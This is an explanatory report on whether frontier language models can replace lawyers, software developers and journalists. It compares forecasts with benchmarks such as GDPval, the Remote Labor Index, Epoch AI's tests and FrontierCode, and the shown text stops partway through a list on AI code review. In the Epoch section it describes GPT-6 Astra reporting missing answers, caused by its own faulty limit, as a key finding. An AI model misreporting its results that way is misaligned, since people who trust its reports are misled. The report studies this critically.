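# Can frontier language models replace lawyers, software developers or journalists, and are improvements between model releases shrinking?

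## What would count as replacing a lawyer, a developer or a journalist?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, summaries, letters and computer code. ChatGPT made these programs familiar to the public in late 2022. They have since become good enough at office work that executives, economists and the workers themselves argue about whether AI can take over professional jobs, and how soon. Lawyers, software developers and journalists are useful test cases because they work largely in text and code, which language models handle well, and because the three jobs differ considerably in how easy the work is to check.

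A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose language models available at a given date. In December 2026, the strongest ones open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A release is the public launch of a new model or a new version of one, and it can change several things at once. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that Fable 5.2 is better than Fable 5.1 at coding, reasoning and vision, produces output up to 30% faster and has a lower price. One model can also be released under two names. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model underneath. Mythos lacks Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only authorised organisations can use it. Anyone who measures progress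 by counting releases therefore has to decide first what counts as one.

On its own, a language model only returns text. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as files, a browser or a code editor. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with memory and instructions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, for example, Mollick (2026), an entrepreneurship professor, describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than twenty minutes of Mollick's time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and picked a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then went through the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and added a marketing plan and prices. Mollick stopped it there,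 before finding out whether it could run the business.

Stories like this are vivid but hard to compare, so researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People arguing about jobs often cite OpenAI's GDPval. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each taking a person seven hours on average, and experienced professionals write the tasks and grade the answers (Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*).

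### Four claims in one sentence

Two more distinctions are necessary before the word "replace" is of any use. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as a reviewed contract, while a job is the whole set of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds. And AI can do work instead of a person, which is substitution, or make the person more productive, which is augmentation. Someone who announces that AI can replace lawyers may then mean any of the following:

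1. A model can do some of a lawyer's tasks.
2. A model can do most of a lawyer's tasks to a professional standard.
3. A law firm can do without the lawyer.
4. The occupation shrinks: fewer people earn a living as lawyers.

People slide from one of these to another in the middle of an argument, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One good demonstration, or a survey of what professionals already hand over to AI, is enough to show that a model can do some of a profession's tasks. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found lawyers, accountants and auditors trying AI on document review and routine analysis. Few people now dispute that models can do some of the work of lawyers, developers and journalists.

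Showing that a model can do most of a profession's tasks well takes far more evidence. Researchers need a sample of tasks that resembles the profession's actual work, including the dull and awkward parts, and experienced graders who compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They also need to count bad failures separately, because a model can do well on average and still serve some clients very badly.

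Even then, "professional standard" is hard to define. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and cross-checks found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells. The agent fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but noticed none of them by itself. A grader would probably say that the final site met a professional standard and the first draft did not. The first draft needed an hour or so of a professor's judgment, or perhaps a clearer request at the start, and Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell which.

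To show that a model can replace a lawyer, a firm would have to let one go, or leave a post empty, and still deliver the same work a year later without hiring someone to check and correct the model's output. No test score can establish this. Tawil notes that even a good model can be held back by licensing rules that restrict which tasks AI may legally perform, unsettled liability for serious mistakes, and the cost of checking. A person may still have to read everything produced by a model that is right 99% of the time, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no milestone an AI company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

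Employment statistics can show whether the occupation shrinks, ideally over several years and in comparison with occupations that AI affects less. The result depends on demand as much as on the technology. Tawil gives the example of four checkout kiosks that replace four cashiers and need one employee to watch them, so employment falls even though a person still works there. In a hypothetical firm of ten lawyers, if a model takes over 30% of the hours that each piece of legal work needs, seven lawyers can do the same amount of work as before. Clients would have to want about 43% more work to keep all ten busy.

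Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much, but quotes the economist David Autor as saying that demand for computer code "appears almost limitless". The same technical advance could therefore shrink one profession and enlarge another.

The four claims therefore cannot be ranked so that each implies the ones before it. In the example of the ten lawyers, three jobs disappear although no model can do even half of what any one lawyer does. A model could also handle most of a developer's present tasks while the number of developers grows, because companies commission software they could not afford before.

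### One working day in each profession

The difference between a task and a job is easier to see over a single working day. The three days described here are illustrations, not survey data.

A commercial lawyer spends the first five hours of the day on a forty-page supply agreement that a client, a maker of machine parts, has received from a large customer. The lawyer reads it, marks the clauses that depart from the client's usual terms, and drafts replacement wording for the liability cap and the notice period. In an hour's call that afternoon, the lawyer learns that the client cares much less about liability than about getting paid within thirty days, because it is short of cash. The lawyer advises conceding on liability and insisting on payment within thirty days, then spends three more hours emailing the other side, supervising a junior colleague and recording time.

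The review starts and ends with a document, and another lawyer could grade it. If a model did all of it, the lawyer would save five hours of the nine-hour day, or four after spending an hour checking the model's draft. Without that check, the model would have done more than half of the day's work measured in hours, but only one of the five tasks. The call is a different kind of work. The most important fact was not in the file until the client mentioned it, and the client acts on the advice partly because a licensed person is responsible for it.

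A software developer might start the day by fixing a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices for customers in one time zone. The developer reproduces the fault, finds and changes the line that causes it, and runs the tests, which pass or fail within minutes. This is checkable work, meaning that a computer can quickly test whether it is correct. After lunch, the team has to decide whether billing should stay inside the main program or become a separate service. That depends on how fast the company expects to grow, who will maintain the billing code, and how much an outage would cost. A model with access to the code can lay out the options, and may well do so better than a tired colleague. But the team can't run a test to see which option is right, and if it chooses wrong, it may not find out until a year later.

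A journalist might be asked in the morning to summarise a sixty-page court ruling in 400 words within an hour. An editor can check that summary against the ruling. In the afternoon, the journalist might interview an official who has doubts about a government contract and has agreed to talk after weeks of cautious messages. The journalist has to judge whether the official is telling the truth, what else would confirm the story, and how much can be published without revealing who the official is. A model can prepare questions and transcribe the recording, but it cannot summarise information that the official has not yet told anyone.

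Benchmarks tend to test tasks that come with the necessary materials and produce something to grade. A high score is weaker evidence about the rest of a job. Models may be good at that too, but finding out requires a separate test. Mollick, who thinks that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, explicitly excludes "most actual jobs", in which using a computer is one task among many. In *A meeting a day keeps the robots away*, the Financial Times columnist O'Connor (2026) suspects that people who predict the automation of white-collar work underrate what other people's jobs involve.

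### A forecast with a date on it

The best-known prediction of that sort came in February 2026 from Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the Financial Times that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, which reproduces the passage, he named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and predicted that most of their computer work would be "fully automated" by AI within 12 to 18 months. He said developers were already using AI for the vast majority of the code they produced. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), noted with some relief that journalists were not on the list, though its writer assumed the prediction applied to them too.

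Angelo's report on the interview appeared on 13 February 2026, so the forecast period ends between February and August 2027. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

What would make Suleyman's prediction right is also not as clear as it sounds, because he spoke of tasks and much of the coverage turned them into jobs. TechSpot told its readers that AI would replace most white-collar jobs, above a post in which the Financial Times had written "most of the tasks". In June, on a podcast from The Verge, a technology site, Suleyman insisted on the difference between tasks and jobs. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treated this as a retraction, and Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, described a reversal. That is a little unfair, since his February wording was already about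 tasks. But readers had some reason to think of jobs, because if AI fully automates most of what a lawyer does at a computer, a firm will at least ask how many lawyers it needs.

"Fully automated" can also mean two things: that a model can do the task without help, which a benchmark can test, or that firms have stopped giving the task to people, which only records of actual use can show. Suleyman's example from software doesn't settle which he meant, because a developer who writes code with an AI's help is an example of augmentation.

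By 7 December 2026, Suleyman had changed his forecast. He now expects models to "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. Lichtenberg calls this slightly roomier than the February version, which is true of its scope and timing. But Suleyman now expects models to beat people rather than match them, and the passage doesn't mention full automation. His forecast is about what models can do, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made one about employment. Tawil quotes Amodei as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That forecast could fail even if Suleyman's came true.

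Both men run businesses that sell AI, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. In February, Suleyman based his forecast on exponential growth in computing power, which he expected to keep making the models better, so the forecast depends on how quickly they are still improving. If each new release adds less than the one before it, progress may be slowing, or companies may simply be releasing models more often.

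## How much professional work can the latest models complete on their own?

Suleyman expects models to match, and soon to beat, people at most professional tasks on a computer. Several research groups have tried to measure how many of those tasks models can already do without help. In tests from 2026, the best models scored from 0% to 86%. Most of that spread comes from which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as success.

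### Matching a professional's version

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

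Other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked the finished versions, without labels showing which came from a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's version at least as good as the professional's. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as a professional would score above 50%. Two equally good professionals who tied a tenth of the time would each score 55% against the other. The score also ignores how bad the losses were, so a model that lost a task because of a clumsy heading would get the same mark as one that lost because it invented a figure. Experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, so GDPval partly measures taste. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind,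 since Grok occasionally identified itself in its answers.

GDPval gives a model easier working conditions than most offices would. Each request contains all the context, so the model doesn't need to ask anyone for information, and it gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. GDPval could therefore include the contract review from the commercial lawyer's day in the previous section, but not the phone call. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a later test of long professional work, the graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, which is probably a higher share than for most managers' emailed requests.

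The people who wrote and graded the tasks had worked for employers such as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, Google and BBC News, so the benchmark includes work from all three professions. However, the scores come from a public set of 220 tasks, with only five per occupation, which is too few to show much about lawyers, software developers or journalists separately.

Scores on those public tasks have since risen above 80%. Mercor, which sells AI developers training data written by professionals, has extended GDPval with new tasks for the same 44 occupations, but every model it lists scores much lower on the extended version.

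| Model | GDPval's public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 ranks last of the five models on the public tasks but first on the new ones. If the new tasks were only harder, all five models would probably score lower but stay in roughly the same order. A likely reason for the change is that OpenAI put the public tasks online in 2025. A model can become good at those particular tasks because they were in its training data or because its developer trained it on similar ones. That would inflate the public scores of some models more than others.

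This comparison has two limitations. Mercor's table labels its figures only as scores, so 65.3% may not mean that Fable 5 equals a professional on 65.3% of tasks, although the original 47.6% can be read that way. Mercor also earns money when AI developers decide that old tasks are no longer useful and they need new ones from experts. The drop is probably too large to be an accident of grading, but it would be more convincing if a group without a financial interest had measured it.

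### Whole projects, accepted or rejected

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from examples of past paid work that they bought from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. Each example includes the brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's work. The 240 projects took people 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as a GDPval task, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

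Evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had commissioned. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They report that evaluators agree more than 94% of the time, though high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails.

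At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026, the rate had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Some sources, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Center first published that figure, and it still appears in HumanProgress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a repost of the Center's announcement. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably scored the other 22 projects later and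 passed three of them. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and today's models may well do better.

Both the models and the scaffold they ran in improved during the nine months of this sixfold rise. The Center gave the newer models more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on computing for each project, compared with $50 for the others. The median freelancer charged $200. If Fable 5 used the full $150 every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, excluding the cost of paying people to check which projects were acceptable.

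The Center also published examples of the work. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center judged that a client would accept none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it showed.

Some of the projects behind the 16% figure, such as ring design, have little to do with law or journalism, which matters when people apply the figure to office workers in general. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included many design, video, audio and architecture projects because they thought earlier benchmarks had concentrated too much on software, research and writing, where models were already relatively good. The index therefore probably understates how much of a lawyer's or journalist's desk work a model can do. It leaves out projects that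 require contact with a client. It also omits much of a developer's job, because the evaluation website couldn't display back-end development (the parts of a program that users never see).

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses long projects from people's working lives, but a program grades the results. The researchers asked more than 250 experts for past projects that had taken days or weeks. Each project had to be a whole piece of work, so moving a running cheetah from one video into another was acceptable, but putting a colour filter on a video was too small. A program also had to be able to check the result. Rebuilding a particular existing game was acceptable because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original, but "Design an RPG game with monsters" was not, because there are endless ways to do it well.

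Sun and colleagues count 1,490 tasks, 323 of which were still waiting for quality control. They keep about nine tenths of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The College Fix's *Far from human level* quotes the team as describing "more than 1,500" tasks from 55 occupations, but the 55 categories in the paper are subfields, which the team made by grouping occupations with similar computer work.

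In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led Agents' Last Exam with a pass rate of 24.0% and Fable 5 had 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the benchmark's hardest level, Sun and colleagues report an average pass rate below 1%, and The College Fix quotes them as saying that every frontier agent they tested there, including Fable 5, scored zero. Which model is better at professional work depends on the type of work, since GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on this test but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects on the Remote Labor Index.

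### What a manager would accept

Most professional tasks are smaller than a 29-hour freelance project, and many don't have to be done brilliantly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT tried to cover this ordinary work. They began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do, and had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, pick out the tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. From these they made 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people who had done the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 as they thought a manager would.

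A rating of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 is as good as an average worker's version, and a 9 is better. Across all 41 models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

These averages include small and old models, and the best models at any given time did better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimum standard rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate the gain at 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on the length of the task.

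Task length made little difference. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the success rate falls by only about 6.6 percentage points. The team's fitted curve gives roughly 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour one. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate in the freelance projects didn't fall at all as the human's working time rose. Length matters much more in coding, where researchers use it to calculate time horizons. In other work, a model may fail a short job because it lacks a necessary ability, such as transcribing music, yet complete a long one that is mostly typing.

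The differences between fields were larger. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%. The study covers only tasks with a substantial amount of text, so the repair figure would cover writing up a boiler inspection but not doing the inspection itself. The business magazine Fortune reported in April 2026 that IT jobs also had below-average success rates in an earlier version of the study.

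That earlier version estimated a success rate of about 65% at the minimum standard in late 2025, and forecast 80% to 95% by 2029. The July version forecasts 88% to 97% by 2030, or 78% to 91% for work better than the average worker's. Mertens and colleagues make these forecasts by extending the trend, in which they estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. A failure rate of 30% in autumn 2025 that halved every two and a half years would fall to 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in late 2030. They call their forecast an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms might slow.

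Even if the forecast comes true, it describes work that is good enough to hand in. The raters judged answers on behalf of an imaginary manager, which makes it easier to accept a document than if they had to send it to a client and stake their own reputation on it. The initial screening also favoured tasks that suit language models. On the other hand, the newest models in the study date from 2025, and current models are considerably stronger.

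Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a much higher standard by testing models on its own work. The first attempt was in early 2026, when senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of the job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article about it. The article looked fine at a glance, but so much was slightly off in style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again. Ho gave models a 5% chance of doing this task successfully by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

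*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) extended this to more of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Each task had a rubric, a list of things the result has to get right, based on what Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

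In one failure, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much they could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. A person who saw that would probably suspect the setup and start again, but GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Every number in such a report can be correct while the conclusion is worthless, and a reader who didn't know about the limit would have no reason to doubt the conclusion.

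Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, they recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people.

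Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Before the October round, Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and the staff had begun to automate it. Because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the zero result slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch is also a small organisation that does unusual work, so its rubric should not be treated as the standard of a typical office. But it asks the question an employer would ask before handing over a task permanently.

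### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Source of the tasks | Judge | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' past work | Experts, without labels | At least as good as the professional's version | 47.6% (Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human evaluators | A client would accept it | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Automatic checks | Full pass | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) |
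| Mertens and colleagues | US catalogue of job tasks | People who have done the job | A manager could use it without edits | Just above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (best models of late 2025) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks its staff do regularly | Grading by hand | What Epoch expects of employees | 82% of the standard on average, no task passed (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Scores differ partly because the tasks differ. A test full of 3D models and video will produce lower scores than one made of text. No selection of tasks is neutral. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from a government catalogue, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most useful, such as chip design, law and software engineering, and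 leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for someone deciding whether an expensive model is worth its price, but it can't show what share of all professional work models can do.

Results also depend on how much of the preparation someone has already done. GDPval's public tasks come with at most 17 files, and the request explains what to do with them. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers law, banking and consulting, each task is set in a simulated workplace with 166 files on average, and the agent has to find the relevant ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval requests, the results got worse. In most jobs, nobody writes down the full request, and working out what is needed is a large part of the task.

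The scoring rule can matter even more. In an invented example, a small museum wants to stay open late one evening a week and commissions a two-page report on which evening to choose. It supplies three years of ticket sales and a folder of staff notes. The brief has ten requirements, such as combining the three years, removing duplicate sales and drawing a chart of visits by weekday, and the last is to recommend the right evening. A model's report meets the first nine but fails the last. It recommends Wednesday because that is the busiest day, but according to one of the staff notes, most Wednesday visitors are school parties who leave by three in the afternoon.

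Suppose a museum pays for a report to find out which evening to choose, and the report includes an excellent chart of visits by weekday but gives the wrong evening. On a test that gives a point for each requirement met and passes any report with at least eight points, the report would score 90% and pass easily. Under the Remote Labor Index's rule, a report passes only if the client would accept it as the work it paid for. The museum's report would fail despite the chart, because it gives the wrong answer to the museum's question.

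The two rules can give very different results. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and its mistakes fall at random, it will get a report completely right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). With 82% per requirement, the share of perfect reports falls to 14%, and with 65% it is about 1%. Real mistakes cluster in hard projects, which leaves more of the easy ones free of errors than this calculation suggests. But some requirements may be hard in every project, which would reduce the number of perfect reports. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earn many of their points on easier items. They found, for instance, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

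The same pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmark grades each requirement as pass or fail and separately compares the models' analysis and presentation. Fable 5 ranks first but fully solves only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models miss whole files or return unusable work, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources, much like the note about the school parties.

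Graders have to notice such details too. Because human experts are slow and expensive, many researchers would like to use an AI judge instead. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both versions of a project in the proper software, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. When the Center tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but its pass rates made AI seem able to do two or three times as much of the work as it actually could.

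One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at it from a few angles, and the Center considers operating such software one of the things current agents do worst. Agents may be getting better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GDPval's automated grader came closer to the experts than the Center's judge did. It agreed with them 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other, though it was grading the simpler output of 2025 models.

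Strict acceptance by a human judge is the more relevant standard for whether a model can replace people, while partial credit better shows how much time a model could save someone who checks its work. If the museum has an analyst who knows about the school parties, the report saves a day or two, and correcting the recommendation takes ten minutes. If the museum commissioned the report so that it wouldn't need an analyst, it will follow the mistaken recommendation to open late on Wednesdays, and few visitors will come. Software developers have an advantage because they can often write tests that catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

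## Can they do the work of software developers?

A coding agent can run automatic tests within minutes and keep changing its code until they pass, and the company that trains the model can use similar tests to reward good attempts. But writing code that passes tests is only part of a developer's job. The developer first has to work out what somebody wants and choose a design. Afterwards, colleagues review the code, somebody maintains it for years, and somebody has to take responsibility when it fails. Agents now do much of the writing and testing alone. People still do most of the rest, although some companies have started to hand review over to agents as well.

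### Working out what to build

Most coding benchmarks give the agent an exact request. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, in which the agent must build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to leave out, explain how to handle odd cases and require a version at least 5,000 times as fast. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, thinks models have become very good at following instructions like these but still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

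Suppose a colleague asks an agent to correct the wrong dates on a company's invoices. The code that prints receipts contains the same mistake, but the colleague didn't mention receipts. A careful developer would check for other places where the date could be wrong. An agent that fixes only the invoices has done what the colleague asked, but customers will keep getting receipts with the wrong date.

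FrontierCode 2.0 penalises this kind of omission. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading criteria describe what a change needs before a maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the project's main code. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one of them scores zero. Any other change earns a weighted share of the points.

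Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. This score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A model could score about the same if half its changes were perfect and the rest failed a blocking criterion, or if 70% of its changes passed every blocking criterion and those earned 70% of the points on average.

Cognition also doesn't give a score for human developers. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and its checks often found cases that the original developers had overlooked. So a good developer working from the same request might score well below 100% too.

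The new version is much harder than FrontierCode 1.1 for most models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading stricter, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from unwritten requirements. But Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, so models that look nearly equal on smaller tasks can differ greatly on larger ones.

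FrontierCode also tests small design decisions, such as whether to reuse the project's existing code. It can't test larger ones, such as whether billing should become a separate service. Someone who knows the company's plans still has to make those.

### Writing code when the answer already exists

Agents can work alone for longest when an existing program shows exactly what the new one has to do. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tests only this kind of work. The agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, the version programmers write and read. Epoch AI says the agent can run the original with any input, read its documentation and look at example tests, but has no internet access. To succeed, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a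 third of which the agent never sees.

Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, when the benchmark launched in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed on the most complex programs. A single task took the 19 days in the title and cost $2,600 to run. Epoch AI has since dropped the smallest programs from its leaderboard and changed the limits on time and computing, so newer scores there aren't comparable with the 56%.

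Import AI reports that the benchmark's developers estimate the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Opus 4.7 also finished one task in 14 hours for $251. The developers believe a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $50 an hour, that person would cost $4,000 to $34,000.

The models had probably seen the source code of many of these programs in pretraining. Epoch AI looked for signs that they had memorised it. Models had rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed to rebuild others for which it did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the result, though it may have helped.

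Hobbyists have used this ability outside benchmarks to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. A finished game contains machine code, which a computer can run but people can barely read. In the strictest form of the hobby, volunteers write new source code that must convert into the same machine code as the original game. This used to take teams of volunteers years, but by October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original.

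On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. According to the technology news site 404 Media, it said that AI had broken the community side of the work. The volunteers weren't doing this for a living, so the closure is no evidence of lost jobs, but it does show that agents can quickly take over difficult technical work when a computer can check the answer. The work didn't involve deciding what players wanted or which design to use, because the game's original developers had made those decisions years ago.

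Some paid work is similar. A company that moves an old system to a new programming language often wants the new version to behave just like the old one. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but the engineers were still involved, so this is augmentation.

### Passing the tests and being merged

For years, the standard way to compare coding agents was SWE-bench, which gives an agent real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects and runs the projects' own tests on its changes. Few projects have tests that cover everything the maintainers care about. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that scores rose from about 1.7% for an early GPT-4 system to more than 70% for the best agents in late 2025. The later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the tasks, so they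 aren't strictly comparable with the early one.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had been trained on some of its problems. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Scores could therefore reflect remembered answers and faulty tests as well as coding ability.

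The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Even a fair test can't show whether a maintainer would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), maintainers reviewed changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 70% of tasks would produce an acceptable change on about 35%.

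The newest agents in that study date from late 2025, and METR gave them no chance to revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally do. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only another hour's work, but somebody had to read them to find that out.

### Review, upkeep and blame

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for others to review. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

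The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI review the code:

- The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.
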